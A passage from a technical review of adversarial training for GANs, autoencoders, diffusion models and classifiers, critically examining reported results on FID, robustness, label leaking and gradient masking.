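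DAT also made the discriminator harder to attack. On MNIST, the average number of PGD steps needed to fool the discriminator with a generated image rose from 3.2 without DAT to 37.4 with it. For real images, the average rose only from 3.9 to 7.4. More steps mean greater resistance, although the paper's text describes these numbers as a reduction.

### FGSM on real images

The Adversarial Symmetric GAN (AS-GAN) of Liu and colleagues uses the FGSM step itself. Each training round first updates the discriminator on clean real images and generated images. It then perturbs the real images with FGSM, updates the discriminator again on the perturbed images and the same generated ones, and finally updates the generator. Like Sun and colleagues' speech recogniser, AS-GAN uses separate updates for the clean and perturbed losses instead of combining them in a weighted sum.

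Liu and colleagues perturb only real images because they see ordinary GAN training as already covering generated ones. A generator update changes its images by approximately

−η · J Jᵀ · ∇ₓV

where η is the learning rate and J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the generator's weights. This resembles a small attack on the discriminator, which then trains on the generator's new images. The resemblance is loose, because J Jᵀ limits the change to directions that the generator can produce, and the next batch starts from different noise. But in one comparison, perturbing real images improved FID from 28.60 to 26.54, and perturbing generated images as well improved it only to 26.24.

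The table shows how much FID improved with two network designs, DCGAN and a ResNet.

| Dataset | DCGAN | With AS-GAN | ResNet | With AS-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.05 | 25.50 | 22.92 | 21.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.60 | 26.54 | 25.63 | 25.38 |
| CelebA, faces | 20.45 | 10.90 | 25.72 | 11.71 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 25.36 | 18.08 | 175.70 | 45.96 |

The gains range from 1% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 to 74% on bedrooms, although Liu and colleagues summarise them as 10% to 50%. The 74% reflects a baseline that had failed almost completely, so it is better evidence that FGSM can stabilise training than that it improves a working GAN. Adding spectral normalisation, the technique used in SNGAN, lowered the ResNet's FID to 5.88 on faces and 8.00 on bedrooms. There are no matching results for spectral normalisation alone, so FGSM's contribution to those scores is unclear.

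Two controls indicate that the benefit depends on the gradient's direction. With ε = 0, the discriminator got a second update on the same images, and the results stayed close to the baseline. Replacing the gradient with Gaussian noise made FID slightly worse than the baseline. The benefit also depends on the size of ε. Values from 0.5/255 to 3/255 helped, 0.2/255 had little effect, and overly strong perturbations did harm because the discriminator learned to classify degraded images as real.

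A single step provided most of the gain. On CIFAR-10, FGSM lowered DCGAN's FID from 28.05 to 25.50, while the best multi-step version, with four steps, reached 24.99. Twelve steps gave 25.12 and took three times as long as FGSM. FGSM raised training time by 33%, from 19.8 to 26.4 seconds per epoch. The paper's figure is about 25% because it divides the extra time by the new total.

After this training, the discriminator recognised 93% of real images perturbed by FGSM, up from 50%. Liu and colleagues did not test the discriminator against a multi-step attack, so it may resist only FGSM.

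Li and colleagues later compared AS-GAN with DAT on CIFAR-10, perturbing both real and generated images in AS-GAN. DAT's FID was lower by about 0.3 points with the original and Wasserstein losses and by 2.1 with a least-squares loss. With the least-squares loss, AS-GAN also did worse than training without regularisation. They report no spread across runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence that either kind of step is better.

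Zhong, Liu and Hsieh (2020), in *Improving the Speed and Quality of GAN by Adversarial Training*, also use sign steps on real images. Their FastGAN gets the image and weight gradients from one backward pass, as Shafahi and colleagues do, and carries the perturbation over to the next step. They report that FastGAN achieves better FID than SNGAN on CIFAR and can be trained on the full ImageNet dataset with two to four GPUs.

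An attacker can realistically target a generator if its input is a photograph rather than random noise. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (2020) adversarially trains face-altering GANs by perturbing the photograph that enters the generator. Unlike DAT's failed variant, this method does not perturb the generated image before the discriminator evaluates it, unless the designer also chooses to attack the discriminator.

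### What an attack does to an autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) can also receive a photograph from an attacker. Below, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the encoder's distribution over codes. As *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) points out, the attacker's target is a whole reconstruction instead of a label. One common attack looks for a small δ that minimises

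‖E(x + δ) − E(x_target)‖₂²

where E is the encoder's code. If it succeeds, the input still looks like x to a person, but the decoder returns something close to x_target. Kuzina (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, also describes an attack with no target, which simply moves the code as far as possible.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, found that most of the damage comes from shifting μ rather than σ. They also derived a lower bound on how far an input can move, in L2 norm, before its reconstruction is as likely as not to be more than r away from the original one. For small perturbations, the bound is approximately

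σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J_μ‖_F

Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation in the code, and p is the probability that a clean reconstruction stays within r despite the encoder's noise. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function, and ‖J_μ‖_F measures how strongly μ responds to the input. With σ_min = 0.5, p = 0.84 and ‖J_μ‖_F = 2, the bound is about 0.25. Halving the encoder's sensitivity doubles the bound. More noise in the code also raises it, but only up to a point, because noise makes clean reconstructions less reliable and so lowers p.

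Standard VAE training does little to keep this sensitivity low. *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the usual loss doesn't control how the encoder behaves away from the training data, where a perturbed image may lie.

### Adversarial training of an encoder

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, applied adversarial training to the VAE in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that runs its diffusion model on the VAE's codes. They used ten PGD steps with an L∞ limit of 8/255 to make the reconstruction of each perturbed image as different as possible from the clean image. They then trained the encoder to reduce

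‖D(E(x + δ)) − x‖₂² + λ · LPIPS(D(E(x + δ)), x) + α · L_orig

D is now the decoder, and LPIPS measures the distance between the features that a pretrained network extracts from two images. The target is the clean image, so the encoder learns to ignore the perturbation. *CAT* (2025), unrelated to the language-model method of the same name, instead trains its autoencoder to reproduce the perturbed image.

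L_orig keeps the mean and log-variance of each clean image's code close to those from the original encoder. The existing diffusion model depends on these codes, so Lee and colleagues also left the decoder unchanged. Fine-tuning took about seven hours on four GPUs.

The table gives reconstruction quality on clean images. PSNR measures pixel accuracy on a logarithmic scale, and higher is better. Lower is better for LPIPS and FID.

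| Dataset and encoder | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 23.68 | 0.14 | 8.79 |
| COCO, adversarially trained | 24.46 | 0.15 | 7.92 |
| COCO, adversarially trained without L_orig | 26.55 | 0.23 | 15.46 |
| ImageNet, original | 23.53 | 0.15 | 3.71 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 24.48 | 0.16 | 3.09 |

PSNR and FID improved on both datasets, while LPIPS became slightly worse. Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can improve fidelity and robustness at the same time. But they don't report results for an encoder fine-tuned on the same losses without perturbations, so the extra training on pixel error may explain some or all of the PSNR gain. The results without L_orig are consistent with this, since PSNR rose sharply while FID and LPIPS got worse.

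They also trained new diffusion models on codes from each encoder. FID was 91.54 with the original encoder and 91.27 with the new one. Both models were still poor after ten epochs, so this comparison can't show whether the new encoder would help or harm a fully trained generator.

To test robustness, Lee and colleagues edited 100 images protected with PhotoGuard, MIST and Glaze, tools that add faint perturbations to images so that AI models can't easily edit or imitate them. They compared the results with edits of the unprotected versions. CLIP similarity compares the content of two images, and a higher score is better.

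| Protection | FID, original encoder | FID, new encoder | CLIP, original encoder | CLIP, new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 | 0.723 | 0.883 |
| MIST | 146.1 | 60.5 | 0.791 | 0.893 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 | 0.841 | 0.907 |

The new encoder undid much of PhotoGuard's protection, even though PhotoGuard's perturbations were twice as large as those used in the encoder's training. It also resisted Nightshade, which adds altered images to a model's training data so that a prompt for a cake, for example, produces a car. The encoder's robustness therefore leaves people who rely on these tools less protected.

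Both encoders received the same protected images, so the perturbations apparently weren't designed for the new encoder. Someone with access to its weights could compute perturbations specifically for it, and the reported tests don't measure how well it would withstand them.

Lowering α, the weight on L_orig, improves reconstruction of images protected by PhotoGuard but reduces quality on clean images. Reconstruction FID on the protected images was 109.5 with the original encoder, 75.9 with α = 0.1, 28.5 with α = 0.01 and 19.9 with α = 0.001. Lee and colleagues chose 0.01 to preserve quality on clean images.

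### Whether one step would be enough

Lee and colleagues did not try a single step, and the GAN results are only indirect evidence that it would work. FGSM captured most of the benefit in the GAN experiments, but those used perturbations of about 1/255 and had a different purpose. FGSM's linear approximation is less reliable at 8/255.

An attack that maximises the distance between the codes of the perturbed and clean images starts with a zero gradient, as in point forecasting, so a single-step attack needs a random start or a target. Lee and colleagues' attack avoids this because the clean reconstruction is never perfect, but a step along its first gradient mainly enlarges errors that already exist. Suppose a reconstruction has an error of 0.1 in one direction and none in another, and the autoencoder multiplies changes in the second direction by ten. The first gradient is zero in the second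 direction, although an attack could do the most damage there. Later steps start from a slightly different point, where the gradient in that direction can be nonzero.

Several earlier studies trained autoencoders on FGSM images to filter a classifier's inputs and protect it from attack. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) computes perturbations against the classifier, then trains the autoencoder to remove them. *Robust Image Classification* (2024) uses FGSM and PGD images in a similar way. Because the perturbations target the classifier, these results show that an autoencoder can learn to remove them, but not that its own encoder becomes robust.

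Making an autoencoder smooth may not require adversarial attacks. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021) describes penalising the gradient of the reconstruction directly, the autoencoder's counterpart to a GAN gradient penalty, and reports much better robustness without worse reconstructions. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, instead train the encoder to recover the codes from which the decoder generated images. They report that this makes the encoder robust without computing attacks during training.

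A direct test would fine-tune the same encoder with one-step attacks, ten-step attacks and no perturbation, then attack each version with many steps computed on its own weights. By the K + 1 rule, single-step training would need about two elevenths of the computation of ten-step training, or a little over an hour instead of seven. That would help, but seven hours is already short for a component that many image generators could share, so there is less reason to accept a weaker attack here than when training a large model from scratch.

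## Diffusion models, where the training target must move with the input

Unlike a classifier, whose output should stay the same when the input changes slightly, the noise predictor in a diffusion model should change its output, because anything added to a noisy image is more noise to remove.

A noisy image x_t mixes a clean image x₀ with noise n in proportions set by ā_t. Adding δ and leaving x₀ alone gives

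x_t + δ = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ( n + δ / √(1 − ā_t) )

The total noise in the perturbed image is therefore n + δ/√(1 − ā_t). A model that still predicted n would leave the perturbation δ in the denoised image.

Suppose δ is 0.02 in every coordinate. At ā = 0.99, the noise in the image has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the target shifts by 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. At ā = 0.19, the standard deviation is 0.9, and the target shifts by only about 0.022. The target has a standard deviation of 1, so these shifts are about 20% and 2% of its typical size, and in a squared loss they differ by a factor of 81. A single ε for all noise levels will tend to be too strong for nearly clean images or too weak for very noisy ones. Making ε proportional to √(1 − ā_t) would shift the target equally at every level.

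Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, call the requirement for classifiers invariance and the requirement for diffusion models equivariance. *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (2026), a later version of the paper, reports an FID of 356.9 for a CIFAR-10 diffusion model they trained for invariance, compared with 7.2 for the same kind of model after ordinary training.

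Exact equivariance can also be wrong, because x_t alone doesn't show whether x₀ stayed the same. Suppose the clean data are single numbers from a Gaussian with variance 1. The best estimate of the noise is then √(1 − ā_t) · x_t. At ā = 0.99, raising x_t by 0.02 should raise the estimate by 0.002, not by the 0.2 that exact equivariance requires, because a small change in a nearly clean input probably reflects a different clean value. At ā = 0.19, the estimate should rise by 0.018, close to the 0.022 that exact equivariance requires. Most small random changes to a photograph look like noise, but so does some fine texture, so a model that learns to treat every small change as noise may remove real detail.

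### Errors that build up during sampling

*Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses a training target that moves with the input to improve generated images. The model is trained on real images with noise added, but during sampling its input is its own previous output, which contains errors from the network and from taking a limited number of steps. Language models trained with teacher forcing have the same problem.

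Their objective is for the model to predict well even on the worst-case input distribution within a certain KL divergence of the training distribution. A model that does this will also predict well on the sampler's inputs, provided that their distribution lies within that range. They prove that this objective is equivalent to predicting noise under a particular perturbation, with the target moved as above. That perturbation is unknown, so they train against the worst one up to a fixed size.

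The proof bounds the L1 norm of the unknown perturbation below b with probability at least 1 − √(2(1 − ā_t)/b), but it doesn't determine what size to use. For a probability of 90%, b has to be 2 at ā = 0.99 and 162 at ā = 0.19. This is another reason to vary ε with the noise level, but the paper's algorithm uses the same step length throughout.

### One backward pass for the perturbation and the weights

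The algorithm adapts the shared backward pass of Shafahi and colleagues:

```
draw a clean image x0, a noise level t and noise n
δ = 0
repeat K times:
    target = n + δ / √(1 − ā_t)
    loss = ‖f(x_t + δ, t) − target‖²
    one backward pass gives the gradients for δ and θ
    δ = δ + step * (gradient for δ) / (its L2 norm)
    θ = θ − learning_rate * (gradient for θ)
```

Here f is the network's noise estimate. The gradient for δ passes through both the target and the network, so the step moves δ toward values that change the network's estimate by the wrong amount.

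The weight gradient is computed before δ changes, so the first of every K updates uses the clean image and the last δ is never used. With K = 3 and a step of 0.1, the perturbations used in the updates have L2 lengths of 0, 0.1 and at most 0.2. A length of 0.2 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than 0.004.

Unlike plain FGSM training, this method takes several L2 steps and moves the training target with the input. It also updates the weights between steps, so each perturbation is one update out of date. This adds almost no computation per update, but each minibatch is used for K updates in a row, so a run of the same length uses only a third or a fifth as many minibatches.

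### Image quality by number of sampling steps

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with adversarial training and compared it with two controls, using the same number of updates for each. One control continued ordinary training. The other, ADM-IP, added Gaussian noise to the input but kept n as the target. The table gives FID for two sampling methods, DDIM and DPM-Solver.

| Dataset, sampler and training | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
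|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDIM, ordinary | 29.30 | 12.06 | 6.80 | 4.15 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM, random noise | 43.15 | 10.47 | 4.58 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM, adversarial | 26.38 | 9.30 | 4.40 | 3.07 |
| CIFAR-10, DPM-Solver, ordinary | 22.98 | 5.29 | 3.41 | 3.12 |
| CIFAR-10, DPM-Solver, random noise | 43.83 | 6.80 | 9.78 | 10.91 |
| CIFAR-10, DPM-Solver, adversarial | 18.40 | 4.81 | 3.28 | 3.01 |
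| ImageNet 64×64, DDIM, ordinary | 60.32 | 15.04 | 8.32 | 5.48 |
| ImageNet 64×64, DDIM, random noise | 76.51 | 18.05 | 8.40 | 6.94 |
| ImageNet 64×64, DDIM, adversarial | 43.04 | 12.15 | 6.20 | 4.67 |
| ImageNet 64×64, DPM-Solver, ordinary | 27.82 | 7.22 | 4.64 | 4.15 |
| ImageNet 64×64, DPM-Solver, random noise | 32.43 | 8.87 | 9.16 | 9.68 |
| ImageNet 64×64, DPM-Solver, adversarial | 17.36 | 5.78 | 4.56 | 4.34 |

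Fewer steps mean larger jumps and larger errors, so if the explanation is right, the gains should be largest at the fewest steps. The ImageNet results mostly fit this pattern. With DPM-Solver, adversarial training lowered FID by 38% at 5 steps and raised it slightly at 50. With DDIM, it lowered FID by 29% at 5 steps but barely changed it at 200 (4.34 compared with 4.38). The CIFAR-10 results with DDIM fit less well, since the relative gain peaked at 20 steps and was still 23% at 200.

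The random-noise control differs from the adversarial method in both the direction of the perturbation and the target. Its fixed target could explain some of its poor results. If the added noise has a tenth of the original noise's standard deviation, the best estimate of n is the total noise divided by 1.01, so the model learns to underestimate the total noise by about 1%. Wang and colleagues don't report results for random noise with a moving target, which would have separated the two effects.

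Diversity barely changed. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generated images cover, stayed within 0.02 of the original model's in all eight comparisons at 50 steps. A classifier trained only on generated CIFAR-10 images reached 91.6% accuracy on real ones, compared with 91.0% for a classifier trained on the ordinary model's images.

### Step size, norm and number of steps

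The results depend strongly on the perturbation step size. On CIFAR-10 with ten sampling steps and a third sampler, IDDPM, FID was 25.48 with a step size of 0.05, 15.88 with 0.1 and 27.57 with 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 21.94, so 0.05 did worse than no perturbation, while the slightly larger 0.1 did much better. This unevenness suggests that chance differences between runs affect the scores. The main results use the best of the three step sizes.

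On ImageNet the best step was 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger images need longer steps because the L2 norm grows with dimension. But an image with four times as many values needs a step only twice as long for the same average change, so this explains a twofold increase rather than a fivefold one.

The L2 norm gave better FID than L1 or L∞ in all four CIFAR-10 settings tested. The L∞ version, the closest to FGSM, still beat ordinary fine-tuning in three of them. With DDIM at 50 steps, for example, its FID was 3.63, compared with 3.07 for L2 and 4.15 for ordinary fine-tuning.

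There is much less evidence on the number of gradient steps. Wang and colleagues chose K from 3 and 5 for diffusion models but report no comparison between values, so their results don't show whether one step would be enough. They also compared their shared backward pass with three-step PGD, at 100,000 weight updates each. The shared version ran 2.6 times as fast and scored better in three of four settings, but both versions were worse than the starting model in two settings. In one of these, DPM-Solver at ten steps, the starting model scored 5.46, the shared version 6.05 and PGD 7.60. The main run, with 150,000 updates, reached 4.81. The results at 100,000 updates fit poorly with the paper's claim that adversarial fine-tuning improves a pretrained model faster than the alternatives.

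### Consistency models

A consistency model maps a noisy image straight to a clean one, so it can generate an image in one step. One way to train it is to take a noisy image, use an existing diffusion model to estimate a slightly less noisy point on the same path, and require the same output for both. Wang and colleagues perturb the estimated point to make training robust to the error in the estimate.

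Here the target doesn't need to shift by δ/√(1 − ā_t), because the model predicts the clean image, which is the same all along the path. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, the algorithm feeds the perturbed point to a slowly updated copy of the network, whose output serves as the target. The network that learns from the loss receives the unperturbed image.

They tested this on text-to-image generation at 512×512 pixels, with a model based on Stable Diffusion and 30,000 prompts from COCO.

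| FID | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.43 | 12.61 | 11.61 | 12.62 |
| Adversarial training | 23.34 | 11.28 | 10.31 | 10.68 |

The relative gain grows from 8% at one step to 15% at eight, the reverse of the pattern on ImageNet. This is plausible because the perturbation simulates an error in the training target rather than one that builds up during sampling. CLIP score, which measures agreement between image and prompt, rose by at most 0.4 points.

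### Training on corrupted images

Briglia and colleagues have a different aim. They want a model that learns clean images from a partly corrupted dataset and withstands attacks on the sampling process. They measure δ in units of the noise, so that the target moves by δ itself, and minimise

‖f(x_t, t) − n‖² + λ_t · ‖f(x_t + √(1 − ā_t) · δ, t) − f(x_t, t) − δ‖²

The second term compares the model's two predictions with each other instead of with the true noise.

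The perturbation comes from a real FGSM step that maximises the distance between the two predictions, so it needs a random start, like the attack on an autoencoder's codes. This distance measures the size of the change in the output, whereas the loss penalises errors in that change. If the network responds too weakly to some perturbations, the attack will therefore move away from them.

The limit on the perturbation varies with the noise level. With Briglia and colleagues' settings, each value of the noisy image can move by up to (1 − ā_t) + κ · 8/255, where κ is random between 0.5 and 2. This limit is 0.03 to 0.07 at ā = 0.99 and more than 0.8 at ā = 0.19, many times larger than Wang and colleagues' perturbations.

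The table gives FID against clean images. In the noisy datasets, 90% of the training images contain Gaussian noise with the stated standard deviation.

| Dataset and training | Clean data | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 7.20 | 58.05 | 102.68 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 28.68 | 24.70 | 24.81 |
| CelebA, ordinary | 3.49 | 54.90 | 96.03 |
| CelebA, adversarial | 19.83 | 14.54 | 16.53 |
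| LSUN bedrooms, ordinary | 9.90 | 53.81 | 95.85 |
| LSUN bedrooms, adversarial | 57.13 | 44.07 | 44.27 |

The method is very effective on noisy data and doesn't require knowing which images are corrupted or by how much. On clean data it raises FID by a factor of four to six. Briglia and colleagues call this increase slight, which is hard to accept, but they acknowledge that the images are smoother and lose fine detail. The adversarially trained models score about the same however noisy the data are, as one would expect if they remove both noise and texture. Raising the weight of the second term from 0.3 to 0.5 smoothed the images too much.

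Random perturbations take less compute but were far less effective. On CIFAR-10 they gave an FID of 79.21 at a noise level of 0.1, worse than ordinary training, and 68.04 at 0.2. Adversarial training takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training.

It also produced fewer near-copies of its training images. This may mean it memorises less, but smoother images would match any particular photograph less closely anyway.

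To test robustness, Briglia and colleagues attacked the partly denoised images inside the sampler, images that an outsider normally can't access. The table gives FID on CIFAR-10 when the attack alters a quarter or all of the 1,000 steps. The last attack averages the PGD gradient over five random noise samples.

| Attack | Ordinary, 250 steps | Adversarial, 250 steps | Ordinary, 1,000 steps | Adversarial, 1,000 steps |
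|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.8 | 19.3 | 243.4 | 127.7 |
| PGD | 55.7 | 22.7 | 248.1 | 128.6 |
| PGD, averaged gradients | 57.6 | 25.9 | 248.6 | 132.6 |

The stronger attacks do only a little more damage than FGSM, so the robustness isn't limited to the kind of step used in training. But at 250 steps the attacked model's FID is better than the 28.68 measured without an attack. The attack may be restoring some of the texture that training removed, in which case FID is a poor measure of the harm.

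Briglia and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues did not test attacks or corrupted data. The two papers therefore don't disagree about whether adversarial training helps diffusion models. Small perturbations improved clean samples in Wang and colleagues' work, while the large ones Briglia and colleagues used made models more resistant to noise but reduced detail. Differences in the loss and in the starting models may also have contributed to the different results.

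### Discriminators and purifiers

Other recent work on diffusion models uses "adversarial training" in the GAN sense. *ADT* (2025) addresses the same mismatch between training and sampling by running the sampler during training and having a discriminator compare its images with real ones. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) adds a discriminator loss to a finished model, but only at lower noise levels, because the model's estimate of the clean image is not very informative when the noise is heavy.

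A diffusion model can also serve as a purifier, which adds noise to an attacked image and then removes it before passing the image to a classifier. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) train purifiers on perturbations that raise the classifier's loss, not the diffusion model's. They reshape each perturbation to resemble Gaussian noise, which diffusion models are trained to remove. They report consistent gains in robustness.

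Liu and colleagues' tests of existing purifiers show that weaker attacks can overstate such gains. On CIFAR-10, one purifier kept the classifier's accuracy at 60.3% against 20-step PGD, but at only 47.3% when the attack averaged its gradient over ten random runs. When the attacker knew every random draw, most of the robustness disappeared. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers resist attacks mainly because randomness hides the most harmful direction, and that they can be poor at removing perturbations.

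## Robustness that exists only against the training attack

A network trained with FGSM can have a low adversarial loss without being robust. One cause is label leaking, where the perturbation carries information about the correct answer and the model uses it. Another is gradient masking, where harmful perturbations still exist but the gradient no longer points towards them.

Kurakin and colleagues define an example's label as leaked if the model classifies the perturbed input correctly when the attack uses the true label, but misclassifies it when the attack does not use that label. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines a model's gradients as masked if they are a poor guide to the direction of the nearest harmful perturbations. Leaking therefore depends on what information the attack uses, while masking depends on the shape of the loss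 around the input and can weaken any attack that follows the gradient.

### Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images

Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking in 2016, in Inception v3 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They trained and tested one network with FGSM, which uses the true label, and another with a sign step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, which doesn't use the true label. The table gives accuracy, with ε on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

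| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At ε = 8, FGSM raised accuracy by 12.1 points, so the supposed attack corrected at least 6,050 mistakes on the 50,000 test images.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute label leaking to single-step attacks being simple and predictable. FGSM moves the image away from the true class, so the pattern of pixel changes depends on that class, and a network can learn to recognise the pattern. The effect vanished with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network and found that it leaked 79 of 10,000 labels at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because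 the network still made more mistakes on perturbed digits than on clean ones.

To fix this, they recommend computing the gradient with the model's predicted label instead of the true one. The perturbed image then depends only on the clean image and the network, so it can't contain any information about the true label that the clean image lacked.

Using predicted labels makes FGSM a fairer test, but it worked badly for training. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained this way classified 40.0% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, barely more than the 36.7% of an ordinary network. Training with steps towards the least likely class gave 72.2%. The 40.0% score is odd because the predicted and true labels give the same FGSM perturbation whenever the network classifies the clean image correctly, as it did for 76.4% of images. The network had therefore failed to learn to resist the attack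 it was trained on. Kurakin and colleagues recommend training with steps towards the least likely class or a random one.

Even this robustness disappeared under a multi-step attack. The network trained on examples perturbed by a single step towards the least likely class scored about 74% against that same attack at ε = 16. When the attack repeated the step many times, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Against repeated FGSM steps, the adversarially trained network scored 23.2%, slightly below the ordinary network's 25.9%.

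### Leaking without training on true labels

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) disputes the idea that the network learns to recognise the pattern. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 using only steps towards the least likely class. It still classified 95.2% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, compared with 92.3% of clean images. Under repeated FGSM steps, its accuracy was 9.2% even at ε = 4. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) also found higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones after both kinds of training.

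These networks had never trained on perturbations computed from true labels, so they had no direct opportunity to learn to decode them. Na and colleagues suggest that the loss rises and then falls along the direction of the perturbation. In similar but smaller networks, the gradient at the perturbed image was on average slightly negatively correlated with the gradient at the clean image for ε between about 1 and 3. Where the correlation is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss.

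A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that moving the input by d gives a loss of

L(d) = 1 − 0.1d + 2d³

and that ε is 0.5. The gradient at d = 0 is −0.1, so FGSM moves to d = −0.5, where the loss is 0.8. This is lower than the clean loss of 1, while the worst permitted loss, at d = 0.5, is 1.2. Small repeated steps from d = 0 also fail, because they stop at a local peak near d = −0.13 with a loss of 1.01. But the misleading region is narrow. From d = 0.25 or d = −0.25, the gradient points the right way, and a further step of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.2 or 1.

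In this example, FGSM raises the model's accuracy even though the model decodes nothing. Accuracy above the clean level is therefore a reliable sign that the test attack has failed, but it doesn't show which of the two faults caused the failure.

### Gradients that mislead near the data

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why single-step training encourages masking. The training objective measures the loss only at the point the single step reaches. A network can minimise this loss equally well by resisting every permitted perturbation or by distorting the loss surface so that the single step produces a harmless perturbation.

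The experiments used the 2016 Inception v3 network, which was adversarially trained on examples aimed at the least likely class, and a new Inception-ResNet v2 trained in the same way. On 1,000 test images, a single-step attack produced 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average gradient was larger after adversarial training, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the loss had not simply become flat.

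They then tried other attacks. One computes the perturbation on a different network and transfers it. Another, called R+FGSM when it uses the true label, starts with a random step of size α:

x′ = x + α · sign(random Gaussian noise)

It then takes a sign step of size ε − α using the gradient at x′. The total change stays within ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient. The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2, with every step aimed at the least likely class. The clean error rates come from the full test set.

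| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarial | Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step from another network, best source | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

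A single gradient step raises the adversarially trained Inception v3's error only 4.6 points above its clean error. Adding a random step before the gradient step raises the error to 64.8%. Perturbations computed on other networks also raise the error more than those computed on the model itself, as Goodfellow and colleagues had seen on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues had expected the opposite. They had found that multi-step perturbations transfer poorly between networks and took this as indirect protection against attackers who can't see the model.

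Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the network's local gradients are worse than random directions. This fits Inception v3, where replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one made the attack stronger, but not the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, where two gradient steps worked better.

Masking still occurred in their MNIST experiments even though they trained with predicted labels throughout, which rules out leaking as the cause. One convolutional network misclassified 3.7% of FGSM images, but 17.1% when a random step came first and 29.3% when the perturbations came from another network. Randomly dropping input pixels during training prevented masking in one architecture. Its error was 11.6% with plain FGSM and 11.1% with the random step, compared with 4.3% and 40.6% without this dropout. The dropout made little difference in the other architectures.

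Using the random step in training did not reliably fix the problem either. An MNIST network trained this way correctly classified over 90% of images perturbed by the training attack, but only 18.0% of those perturbed by 20-step PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues propose to fix this by taking some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, because the network being trained can't weaken perturbations that don't come from its own gradient. For the best Inception v3 trained this way, error under the worst transferred attack fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while error on clean images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. Attacks that used the network's own gradient, either after a random step or over many steps, remained about as damaging as before.

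Gradient masking still misleads evaluations of defences newer than these image classifiers. The 2024 paper on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" examined a defence whose loss surface was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to find harmful perturbations. Two existing tests would have revealed the problem.

### Can later tokens leak into earlier ones?

A language model's training targets are its own input shifted by one place, so label leaking could take a different form. Write e_i for the embedding of token i and ℓ_t for the loss on predicting token t + 1 from the tokens up to t. The gradient that FGSM uses at token i is

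g_i = ∂ℓ_i/∂e_i + ∂ℓ_{i+1}/∂e_i + …

and it runs to the end of the text. Every term depends on a token that the model has yet to predict. The causal mask, which stops a position from receiving information about later tokens, doesn't prevent this, because the program adds the perturbation to the input before the second forward pass. Position i then receives an input that depends on token i + 1.

Suppose the next token is either A or B, and the model scores them by the dot product of the embedding e with (1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively. FGSM adds (−ε, ε) to the embedding if A is correct and (ε, −ε) if B is correct. A network that can identify the clean embedding can therefore predict the next token from the direction of the perturbation, however small ε is. When A and B are equally likely, this would cut the loss on perturbed text from 0.69 to nearly zero. Identifying a clean embedding may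 be easier than recovering a clean image, because the embedding must be one of the rows in the embedding table.

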